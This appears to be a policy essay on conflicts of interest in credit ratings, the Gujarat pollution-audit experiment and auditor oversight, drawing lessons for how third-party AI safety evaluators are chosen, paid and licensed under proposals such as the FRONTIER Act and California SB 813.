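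Frank Partnoy, a law professor, has a less flattering explanation for the agencies' success. In the mid-1970s, American regulators began to rely much more on ratings from a few recognised agencies, for example to decide how much capital a financial firm must hold against its bonds. In *What's (Still) Wrong with Credit Ratings?* (Partnoy, 2017), he argues that a rating became a kind of licence. An issuer needed one to reach many investors, so it would pay even if the rating contained no new information. This helps explain why agencies that performed so badly before the 2008 financial crisis remained highly profitable after it, though it can't fully explain the switch to issuer fees, which Moody's made before regulators' reliance grew.

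Whatever led rating agencies to start charging issuers, the switch gave them a conflict of interest. Investors who rely on a rating usually want it to be accurate, while the issuer who pays for it wants it to be high.

### Inflation and shopping

Ratings can be too high for two reasons. In rating inflation, an agency softens its judgement to win or keep a customer. In rating shopping, the issuer asks several agencies, each gives its honest opinion, and the issuer publishes only the highest rating.

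Before the financial crisis, issuers could shop for ratings fairly easily because an agency would typically show the issuer a proposed rating and collect its full fee only if the issuer used it. An earlier draft of *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) quotes Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's ratings business, as acknowledging in 2008 that there was "a lot of rating shopping".

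Shopping for ratings can distort them even when nobody lies. Suppose each agency is right on average, but its ratings have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one notch. If an issuer gets three ratings from different agencies and publishes only the highest, the published rating will on average be about 0.85 notches too high (the exact figure is 3/(2√π)).

| Ratings the issuer obtains | Average error of the highest | Chance that the highest is at least one notch too generous |
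|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56 notches | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85 notches | 40% |
| 5 | 1.16 notches | 58% |

An investor who knew that the issuer had obtained three ratings could subtract 0.85 notches. But the investor sees one rating and doesn't know whether there were others.

The distortion grows in proportion to the agencies' errors. If the typical error were two notches, the best of three ratings would be about 1.7 notches too high. The distortion shrinks if the agencies tend to make the same mistakes, because their ratings then differ less. If the typical error were one notch and half of its variance came from a mistake all three agencies shared, the best rating would be about 0.6 notches too high. But all three ratings could then be badly wrong together, and a second opinion would not reveal it.

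The remedies also differ. Punishing dishonest analysts would not stop issuers from shopping for ratings, because shopping can happen even when every analyst is honest. Requiring issuers to publish every rating they obtain would largely solve that problem, but it would not prevent an agency from softening its opinion before giving it.

### Complex products and booms

Issuers had paid for ratings since the 1970s, but the worst failures came more than 30 years later. Skreta and Veldkamp offered one explanation in 2009. In their model, every agency makes an unbiased forecast and the issuer can shop for the most favorable one. The agencies nearly agree about simple assets, so the issuer gains little by shopping, but their forecasts for complex assets vary more, and the most favorable one is far too optimistic. An industry's conflicts of interest could therefore be harmless for decades and then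 cause trouble when its products became harder to judge.

In Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro's model, the agencies can also be dishonest. An investment is equally likely to be good or bad, and only bad investments can default. The agency gets a private signal of an investment's quality that is right more often than not. Some investors understand the agency's conflict of interest, while others take ratings at face value. An agency that gives a good rating to an investment that later defaults damages its reputation and loses future profits.

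An agency that gets a bad signal about an investment can report it honestly and earn nothing, because no issuer will buy a bad rating, or it can give a good rating for a fee and risk losing future business if the investment defaults. Suppose, for illustration, that the agency's signals are right 90 per cent of the time, that a bad investment has a 20 per cent chance of default, and that a default would cost the agency $10 million in future business. Inflating the rating then has an expected cost of $1.8 million (0.9 × 0.2 × $10 million), so the agency will do it for any fee above that. If a boom cuts the chance of default to 5 per cent, the expected cost falls to $450,000. Booms also bring in more investors who trust ratings, which makes a good rating more valuable to the issuer. The model therefore predicts that ratings will be least reliable during booms.

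Bolton and colleagues also found that having two agencies can be worse than having one, because the issuer gets a second chance at a good rating, even though investors could in principle learn more from two. Their model predicts that agencies will be more lenient with their most important customers, and the mortgage business had a few of these. In a sample of deals backed by subprime mortgages (home loans to people with poor credit), regulators found that 12 firms had arranged 80 per cent. In the model, agencies would have no reason to inflate ratings if issuers had to pay upfront, whatever the result. But issuers could still shop for the best rating unless they had to disclose every one, and an agency sure of its fee would have less reason to do careful work.

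We can't tell from the financial crisis which model is closer to the truth, because the mortgage securities at the centre of it were both unusually complex and sold in a boom. Separating ratings inflation from ratings shopping takes more detailed evidence.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

The cleanest test of how issuer fees affect ratings comes from the 1970s, when for about four years Moody's charged issuers while S&P still charged investors, and both rated many of the same bonds. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. They used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark, so that a general change in bond risk could be ruled out as the reason for any change in S&P's ratings.

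Before S&P started charging issuers in July 1974, it gave lower ratings than Moody's. Its ratings then rose until the difference disappeared. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up from A to AA. That cut the issuer's interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, saving it about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

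S&P raised its ratings only for bonds likely to bring in higher fees, where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, and bonds of lower credit quality, where the issuer had more to gain from a better rating. This makes an innocent cause less likely. Issuers might have started showing S&P reassuring confidential documents, for example, but better information would not obviously have favoured just those bonds. The comparison can't establish which agency's ratings were more accurate before 1974, so it is good evidence that issuer fees raised ratings but rather weaker evidence that they made ratings less accurate.

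### Adjustments to the mortgage-era models

The distortions in ratings of collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs, were much larger than the modest effect in the 1970s. To make a CDO, a bank gathered a pool of loans or bonds and sold claims on the income in slices called tranches. Holders of the top tranche got paid first and holders of the bottom tranche took the first losses, so the top tranche could be fairly safe even if the loans in the pool were not. The rating agency decided how big the AAA tranche could be. The bigger it was, the more the bank could sell at AAA prices.

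Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, obtained one major agency's records on 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. They compared the share of each CDO that the agency's computer model supported rating AAA with the share that the agency approved as AAA.

The agency's analysts often departed from the model, usually in the bank's favour. In their 2009 draft, Griffin and Tang reported that 84 per cent of the adjustments were upward and the average adjustment added 12.1 percentage points to the AAA share. The CDOs that did worst in the model received the largest upward adjustments. In the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA share of 42.6 per cent on average, but the agency approved 69.4 per cent. The analysts changed almost nothing in the top fifth.

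An experienced analyst may be right to overrule a model if they know something it leaves out. But Griffin and Tang found that neither the manager's experience nor extra protections such as insurance explained the adjustments. The agencies also later downgraded the CDOs with large adjustments more severely than the others. If the analysts had been using good private knowledge, those CDOs should have held up about as well as the rest.

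The agency was also applying the wrong standard. Before April 2007, 91.2 per cent of AAA-rated CDOs met only its requirement for AA. Taking both problems together, Griffin and Tang estimated that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection for a BBB rating. Most of these CDOs were hit by the same nationwide collapse in house prices, so they provide much less evidence than 916 independent failures would.

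S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that regulators had found no evidence of the company compromising its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang thought this seemed correct, in the sense that investigators had gone through more than two million emails and found only a few embarrassing ones. In the most famous, an analyst wrote that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". In 2000, the accounting industry had made much the same claim about audits. Griffin and Tang learned more by counting the adjustments in each direction, which didn't depend on finding written evidence of a bad motive.

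*Did Subjectivity Play a Role* covers a single agency, so it can't show how much banks were shopping. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* studies the same market and compares CDO tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P with tranches rated AAA by only one of them. The tranches with two AAA ratings defaulted more often. If shopping had been the whole problem, they should have been safer, because the bank had not hidden the second opinion. Investors evidently expected them to be safer, since they paid extra for them. Each agency also tended to adjust its result upwards when its competitor had used more lenient assumptions. The agencies seem to have been matching each other's leniency, which the study calls catering, and a rule that issuers must publish every rating would not have prevented this.

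### Did competition make ratings worse?

Before the crisis, many policymakers thought that more competition would improve ratings. Fitch's growth made it possible to test this, because it grew much faster in some industries than in others. In the typical industry, its share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examined how ratings from Moody's and S&P changed where Fitch's market share grew most.

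Their ratings went up and became less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded. The ratings also got worse at predicting default. Where Fitch had a small share of the market, companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share.

Becker and Milbourn found that accounting ratios predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the ratings there had not deteriorated because defaults were harder to predict. They suggest that competition reduced the future profits an agency could expect from a good reputation, which gave it less reason to protect one.

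The finding that competition pushed ratings up is disputed. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examines Fitch's growth with a different method of controlling for hidden differences between industries, and finds no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. It doesn't settle whether ratings became worse at predicting default. Overall, this evidence doesn't establish that adding more checkers makes checking stricter or that competition does harm.

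### Does an independent agency do better?

A few agencies still charge investors, so researchers can compare them with the big three. Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013), in *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings*, compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which subscribers pay. Moody's was slower to spot companies heading for default. It avoids changing its ratings often because some investors want stability, but it was still slower after the researchers allowed for this. Moody's was also worse at ranking companies from safest to riskiest.

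However, two agencies can differ in staff, methods and customers as well as in who pays them, and other comparisons have come out differently. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* (2019) shows that the lead of investor-paid agencies shrank after American reforms began in 2002, and that each kind of agency then sometimes changed its ratings first. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared all three big agencies with Egan-Jones, which charges investors. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and at best equally accurate. S&P and Fitch have the same conflict of interest, so something other than who pays must account for the difference between them.

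One likely factor is access to private information. *The Usefulness of Credit Ratings for Accounting Fraud Prediction* (Huang, Kraft and Wang, 2023) tested whether downgrades and other negative announcements gave early warning that a company was falsifying its accounts. It studied 177 frauds between 1999 and 2018 at companies rated by both S&P and Egan-Jones. On average, S&P's first warning came 83 to 121 days before Egan-Jones's.

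In an article on the study for business readers, Huang and Wang write that companies show S&P their budgets, forecasts and loan agreements under a promise of confidentiality, and that its analysts visit in person and question senior executives. A company committing fraud won't hand over the proof, but its managers have to answer many questions consistently. S&P and Moody's began downgrading Parmalat, an Italian dairy company, in November 2002, about a year before it admitted to hiding billions of euros of debt. In mid-2003, most stock analysts were still advising investors to buy or hold its shares.

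The warnings improved prediction slightly. Without ratings, a standard statistical model classified 54 per cent of cases correctly. Adding S&P's warnings raised that by about 2.5 percentage points, and adding Egan-Jones's raised it by about one. S&P's warnings reduced the share of frauds the model missed, while Egan-Jones's slightly increased it. S&P's record also improved after 2008, when agencies faced more scrutiny and new liability, but Egan-Jones's did not.

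Huang and Wang conclude that private access outweighed the conflict of interest. That seems right for detecting fraud, but S&P has both the access and the conflict, so the study can't show that the conflict does no harm. An agency with S&P's access that was paid by investors, as Egan-Jones is, might have done better than either. When issuers pay, they hand over their documents because they want a rating, but a law could require them to show those documents to an agency paid by someone else. Huang and Wang suggest that regulators could give investor-paid agencies more access.

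Douglas Lucas, who had worked on UBS's research into mortgage securities, makes a different argument in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023). Issuers sold $509 billion of new subprime bonds in 2006, but almost none after 2007. For two years, S&P therefore had no new subprime deals to win and a strong reason to restore its reputation by correcting its existing ratings. In April 2008, UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in a widely followed set of indices would lose at least some principal, and even more eventually defaulted. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 bonds investment grade, including 24 that it rated AAA.

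Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts simply weren't good at their job. For decades the company hadn't needed good analysts to make money, because regulators required ratings and issuers preferred generous ones. If he is right, ending issuer fees would not bring back skills the agency had already lost.

His evidence is striking, but S&P had other reasons to be slow to downgrade. Cutting a bond from AAA to junk amounts to admitting a mistake, which is hard even when no fee depends on it. A downgrade could also have helped investors who wanted to sue, and in 2015 S&P paid $1.5 billion to settle a government lawsuit over its ratings. S&P was also still earning fees on other kinds of debt. The episode therefore doesn't prove incompetence, but it does show that ratings can stay wrong long after the original incentive has gone.

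In the agencies' defense, ratings did contain information even in the worst part of the market. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, found that mortgage securities and CDOs with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years than those with lower ratings. This is compatible with everything Griffin and Tang found, because an agency that rated every bond three notches too high would still put them in the right order. That order helps an investor choose between two bonds, but it doesn't help one who is allowed to buy only AAA bonds and relies on AAA meaning what it used to.

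### Private credit in 2026

The same worries have returned in private credit, meaning loans that investment funds and other lenders make directly to companies and that rarely trade on a public market. American life insurers have become major buyers. Nearly half of the bonds they own are now privately placed, meaning the issuer sold them directly to a few investors, according to *Private credit now dominates life insurer bonds as NAIC rewrites the rulebook* (Rosanes, 2026). The NAIC is the association of American state insurance regulators.

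Many of these investments have a private letter rating, which the agency gives to the parties involved and does not publish. In October 2025 the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, warned that ratings of loans held by American insurers may have been systematically inflated. It found that insurers linked to private equity firms relied on private letter ratings for a quarter of their investments in 2024. Moody's calculated that American insurers held $807 billion of opaque, hard-to-sell assets at the end of 2025, a fifth of their holdings. Both findings appear in the World Socialist Web Site's *Insurance companies use rate shopping to boost returns from private credit* (2026). In June, The Royal Gazette's *Ratings understate private-credit investment risk, study finds* (2026) reported research that also found that ratings systematically understate risk.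 Moody's has a commercial interest in the issue because smaller rivals issue many of the private ratings, but the Bank for International Settlements does not.

An insurer has to hold less capital against a bond with a higher rating, which leaves it more money to invest. It may therefore want a generous rating as much as the borrower does. Charging investors instead of borrowers may not make ratings honest, because an investor who mainly needs to satisfy a regulator may not want an accurate rating. Private letter ratings are also harder to check than public ones, because outsiders never see them and so can't compare them with later defaults.

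Regulators have begun to respond. The NAIC is adding checks on insurers' ratings and on how they value their assets (Rodriguez, 2026, *NAIC targets $1.2 trillion in insurer private credit with tighter solvency rules*), and it has questioned the ratings on debt that pays for AI data centres (Paul Lucas, 2026, *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure*). In October, Moody's warned about funds that repackage private loans as rated notes for insurers, which reduce the capital an insurer needs but carry untested credit risk (Rosanes, 2026, *Life insurers' fastest-growing private credit vehicle draws NAIC scrutiny*). Nobody will know how inflated these ratings are until a serious downturn, when it will be too late for insurers to choose differently.

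### How far the comparison with AI holds

A frontier developer that hires outside evaluators is in much the same position as a bond issuer. It can approach several, see their results, and decide which to mention in its system card. Evaluators are likely to disagree about AI models more than rating agencies disagree about an ordinary company's bonds, because their methods are newer and they have hardly any past failures to learn from. Skreta and Veldkamp's reasoning implies that this disagreement makes shopping for a favorable evaluation more rewarding. It would help to require developers to register each outside evaluation before it begins and later publish the result, or at least show it to a regulator.

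Evaluators may also be under more pressure to please a customer than rating agencies are. Thousands of companies issue bonds, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so an evaluator that lost one could lose a large part of its income. If a law requires developers to have a certificate, some will want whichever is easiest to get. Their business customers might too, if they only need something to show their own insurers or regulators. The Illinois compliance audits that begin in 2028 could create some of this demand for easy certificates.

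The fraud study supports giving evaluators deep access to a developer's records and staff, even if the developer pays them. An independent evaluator that sees only the public version of a model may, like Egan-Jones, have good incentives but too little information.

Credit ratings are easier to check against outcomes than developers' safety certifications are, because bonds default often enough to count. If an agency gives the same grade to 1,000 bonds and expects 1 per cent of them to default, there should be about ten defaults. If there are 30, the agency was almost certainly too generous. Catastrophes from AI are too rare for this kind of check. Even for bonds, Becker and Milbourn describe the feedback as slow and imprecise, because defaults are infrequent and may come years later.

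Bond researchers could also check a rating against other evidence, such as another agency's rating of the same bond or the interest rate investors demanded. AI safety has no market price, and two evaluators seldom run the same tests on the same model. The defence that ratings at least put bonds in the right order doesn't work for AI safety either, because a developer that ranked all its models correctly but set its safety threshold too low would still release dangerous ones.

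Griffin and Tang's method would carry over well to AI, because it doesn't require waiting for a failure. A developer could record its test results before anyone interpreted them, then log every later adjustment and whether it made the model look safer or more dangerous. An outsider with access to the log could count the adjustments in each direction. OpenAI's practice of treating refusals on biology tests as correct answers would count as an adjustment that made the model look more dangerous, and Anthropic's one-sided follow-up to its staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 would count as one that made the model look safer.

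## Do audits become more honest when the audited firm no longer picks and pays the auditor?

Comparisons between rating agencies can't isolate the effect of who pays, because the agencies also differ in other ways. A better test would be to change who picks and pays the auditors for some firms but not others, then check whether the auditors' reports were true. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment of this kind on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

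### Audits that cost less than the measurements

Gujarat's High Court created the audit system in 1996 because government inspections were not controlling industrial pollution. Factories likely to pollute heavily had to hire and pay an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

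The court had tried to limit the conflict of interest. Audit teams needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and no audit firm could stay with a factory for more than three years in a row. The regulator could disqualify an auditor for a false report and close a factory that filed no report.

These safeguards didn't work. Auditors and factory managers told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of factory in the study, cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them.

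### Four changes at once

The experiment covered all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to use private audit firms. Duflo and colleagues randomly chose 233 for a reformed system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the reformed system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever the report said. The fee was enough to cover the cost of real measurements and a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a back-check, but the engineers arrived unannounced.

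In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy, which they judged by comparing the auditors' readings with the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of factories under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the results did not affect their pay. The researchers could therefore compare reported pollution with actual pollution under both systems.

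### False readings just below the limit

The clearest evidence of false reporting was for suspended particles, an air pollutant with a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported 7 per cent of factories as over the limit, while the back-checks found 59 per cent over it. The auditors' figures were also concentrated just below the limit.

| Share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
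|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Readings can cluster just below a limit without anyone lying. Factories might spend only enough on filters to comply, or the government might have set the limit at a level that most factories could just meet. In either case, the back-checks would have shown the same cluster, but they did not. They also showed more very clean factories than the auditors had reported, so many auditors were apparently writing down a safe figure rather than adjusting a true one.

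Under the old system, auditors reported that about 84 per cent of readings across all the pollutants were within the limit, compared with 56 per cent in the back-checks. So auditors falsely reported compliance in about 29 of every 100 readings. The reform reduced this by 23 readings in every 100, or about 80 per cent, though some false reporting remained, as the table shows.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. These firms reported more pollution at the factories where the reform applied. So the reform did not work just by attracting more honest auditors. It also can't have worked just by making the firms richer, since a richer firm could have done better audits everywhere.

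### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the reformed group. Most of the difference came from cleaner wastewater, and the difference in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. The regulator's records suggest that factories slightly over the limit cut little because they had little to fear from an honest audit. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, compared with more than 70 per cent when they found more than ten times the limit.

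The size of the improvement is less certain than the change in the reports. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system contributed a good deal to the average, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings reduces the estimate by nearly half. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the factories had histories of violations. They tentatively put the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

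### Which of the changes mattered?

The experiment can't show whether taking the choice of auditor away from the factory was essential. Every factory in the reformed group got a randomly assigned auditor, central payment and back-checks together, and there were too few factories to test each change separately.

The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes. Reported pollution in the reformed group fell during the first year, then rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. The bonus probably made reports more accurate, but the researchers did not withhold it from a random set of auditors, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise.

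Back-checks also seem to have had an effect of their own. During the surprise visits to factories under the old system, auditors who had recently had a client back-checked became more accurate at those factories too, presumably because they realised that the engineers might turn up anywhere. This suggests that adding checks might help even if clients still choose their auditors, but Duflo and colleagues call the finding tentative.

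They expect each change to be weak without the others. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the money and invent the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, one with a reputation for leniency will keep getting work, even if some of its readings are checked. A randomly assigned auditor may still skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them. These arguments are plausible economic reasoning, but the experiment did not test them.

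The fees came from money raised for the study, so we also don't know whether factories would have accepted a compulsory charge. Two years may have been too short for some problems to appear. In a permanent system, for example, auditors might start bribing the engineers who do the back-checks.

### When the client still chooses

Motorists who need an emissions certificate can often choose which garage tests their car. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013) studied 28 million of these tests at more than 11,000 American garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates. They were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient.

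The government restricted what these garages could charge, which left less room to compete on price, and an easy pass was one of the few other things they could offer. The study did not assign competitors at random, and busy areas could differ from quiet ones in other ways. But garages lost customers whose cars they failed, which supports the explanation that competition encouraged leniency. The research on Fitch's growth left it unclear whether competition raised credit ratings. The case against competition is stronger for garages, where the customer wants a pass and the harm from a dirty exhaust falls mostly on other people.

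In US financial auditing, companies still choose and pay their auditors, but government-mandated inspectors check the auditors' work. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Its inspectors review the working papers from a selection of each audit firm's audits, and the board can fine or bar auditors. As Duflo and colleagues note, three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted to make companies change auditors regularly, but that proposal failed.

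The best evidence on these inspections comes from foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Some governments refused to let the inspectors in, so auditors open to inspection can be compared with those who were not. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might fail and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients' accounts also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that investors responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after inspections began, which suggests that they trusted the figures more.

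Neither study had a direct measure of the truth like the Gujarat back-checks, so more warnings could mean better audits or just more cautious auditors. Still, the two studies suggest that public inspection improves auditing even if the client still chooses the auditor.

Inspections can also be compromised. In 2019 the accounting firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits inspectors planned to review and had improved the files beforehand. The auditors in Gujarat could not have done this, because the engineers measured the factory's pollution again instead of relying on the auditor's records.

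### Licensed verifiers for AI

Several proposals would have private organisations verify the safety of AI systems under government supervision. Most let the developer choose its verifier and rely on licensing to keep the verifier honest.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped originate the idea. Their paper *Regulatory Markets* proposes that governments set the outcomes they want and require companies to buy oversight from licensed private regulators. These regulators would compete to find better and cheaper ways of achieving the outcomes. Governments would hold them accountable for the results, so they would not have to write detailed technical rules.

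Fathom, a nonprofit, has turned a similar idea into model legislation, described in its *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI*. A state would set safety goals and license independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Each IVO would develop its own technical criteria and certify the AI systems that meet them. Developers would volunteer for certification to earn a seal of approval and perhaps some legal protection. An IVO that lost its independence from the industry would lose its licence.

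The most detailed proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026. The bill went to two House committees and has not advanced further, according to *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on the legislative tracking site LegiScan. It would require verification of the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years.

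Under the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer hires a licensed IVO of its choice. The IVO must judge whether the developer's protections are adequate, which goes well beyond the Illinois audit of whether a company followed its own framework. It must report at least every six months and send each report to the government and the developer at the same time.

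A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would grant the licences. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan with its own benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the IVO lost its independence, if its methods became obsolete, or if the models it had verified turned out to lack adequate protection. In that last case, the IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

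The bill would also require developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI to get a yearly compliance audit, and would bar them from making the auditor's fee depend on the result. The section on IVOs has no such ban and leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary must write within 180 days. A ban would help, but a developer could still punish an unfavorable result by hiring someone else the next year.

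California's Senate Bill 813 requires a state agency to certify IVOs by January 1, 2028, according to Stan's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Governor Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026, together with a law that creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from certain audits. OpenAI supported both bills, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A software industry association opposed them because they would add Californian rules while national and international standards were still developing.

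Connecticut has authorised a voluntary trial, which the law professor Gabriel Weil describes in his essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs, and their certificates would help companies in court but not protect them completely. Virginia has only ordered a study of the idea.

| Proposal | Who picks and pays the verifier | Who licenses verifiers | Status in December 2026 |
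|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | Developer, which must buy oversight | Government | Academic proposal |
| Fathom's model | Developer, if it takes part | State or federal government | Basis for several bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer hires a licensed IVO | Under Secretary of Commerce | Before House committees |
| California SB 813 | Developer, in the version Weil criticised | State Government Operations Agency | Signed; certification due by 2028 |
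| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer, according to Weil | State consumer protection department | Authorised in 2026 |

### Weil's objection

Weil wrote his essay in July, when SB 813 appeared to have failed, but his main argument doesn't depend on the bill's fate. He thinks competition among IVOs will make them laxer because developers will choose the most lenient one, much as bond issuers shopped for ratings. Supporters think competition will produce better methods.

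Supporters answer that IVOs need a licence, which the government can revoke. Fathom also wants rules on conflicts of interest and financial independence. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* criticises an OpenAI proposal for letting developers hire their own auditors without such protections. Supporters also argue, in a Fortune (2026) article on the FRONTIER Act, that compulsory verification would attract engineers and auditors to the field. Most of the expertise is now inside the companies being checked.

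Weil replies that licensing brings back the problem that IVOs were supposed to solve. Governments would use private verifiers because they lack the expertise to judge frontier AI systems themselves. But an agency that can't judge a system would also find it hard to tell whether an IVO had judged it well. If a government could build an agency skilled and independent enough to do this, it would need IVOs much less.

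The Gujarat experiment suggests that Weil overstates this difficulty. The regulator there was responsible for about 20,000 factories and could not have measured them all properly, but checking a sample of the auditors' work took far fewer people. A government might be able to check a few AI assessments a year, even if it could not carry out all the assessments itself. It would still need some excellent engineers, either on its own staff or borrowed from a university.

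But Weil is right that the threat of losing a licence may be weak. The FRONTIER Act would punish an IVO for verifying models that lack adequate protection, but if the danger is a rare catastrophe, nobody may discover the mistake for years. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could disqualify dishonest auditors, but they still invented readings because nobody routinely checked them.

Fathom itself has doubts about relying on competition for catastrophic risks. It thinks verification should be compulsory for those risks and voluntary for lesser harms, and says a competitive marketplace suits voluntary verification better. Fathom therefore concedes a good deal to Weil, because catastrophic risks are the main reason for wanting IVOs.

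### Other ways to choose and pay

A regulator could assign an evaluator to each developer and set the fee. This is closest to what worked in Gujarat, and it would stop developers from looking for the most lenient evaluator. Choosing the evaluator at random would also stop a government from sending a hostile one to a company it disliked. The developer could still pay, as long as it had no say in who received the money.

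Random assignment would be harder with AI developers than with textile factories. In the experiment, dozens of audit firms could all take the same standard measurements. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model can help with biological weapons, and fewer still can also test it for sabotage. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complicated fields such as financial auditing, assignments should last longer than a year, though this gives auditors and the firms they audit more time to grow close.

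Duflo and colleagues knew of no market in which the audited party did not directly hire its auditor. English local government is a near exception, because a central body appoints auditors for nearly all councils and sets their fees. But auditors finished only about 1 per cent of councils' 2022–23 audits on time, partly because there were too few qualified staff. A regulator that assigned AI evaluators would therefore also have to ensure that there were enough of them and that the fees covered the work.

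An industry levy would collect money for audits from all developers and let an independent body spend it. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that each leading company contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company spending $100 billion would pay $50 million. A nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them between the companies they evaluate after a set period. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) also proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Fathom reports that Anthropic has endorsed pooled funding.

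A levy would have to be compulsory to be reliable. If companies could stop contributing, the largest could threaten to leave after a bad report, and there are so few frontier developers that losing one could wreck the fund's budget. The fund would have to pay for computing as well as salaries. According to Stan, METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. An evaluator that needs donated credits still depends on the company it is investigating, even if a fund pays its staff.

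A levy also has the advantage of working with any method of choosing evaluators. American nuclear operators already do something like this with INPO, their joint inspection body. They fund it collectively, and a plant that gets a bad grade can't switch to a more lenient inspector.

Customers could also pay for verification. A hospital or bank might want a reliable report on a model before buying access to it. But customers would have trouble sharing the cost, as investors did with credit ratings, and some might prefer a lenient report, as some insurers seem to.

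Weil objects to having customers pay auditors because customers care mostly about risks to themselves. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their goods, yet he thinks the tests stay rigorous because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could electrocute. By contrast, if a criminal used an AI model to attack a power grid, most of the victims would never have bought anything from the developer. Weil would rather have insurers choose the evaluators, because insurers would have to pay for some of the damage.

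No payment system would remove every reason to please a developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1, a set of independence rules written by a group of AI evaluators, has a check on employment that misses pending job offers, and that it can't deal with evaluators who soften a report because they hope to be invited back. If a regulator assigned the evaluators and the developer had to admit them, that would solve the problem of invitations. Job offers would need a separate rule, such as a ban on working for a developer for a year or two after evaluating it.

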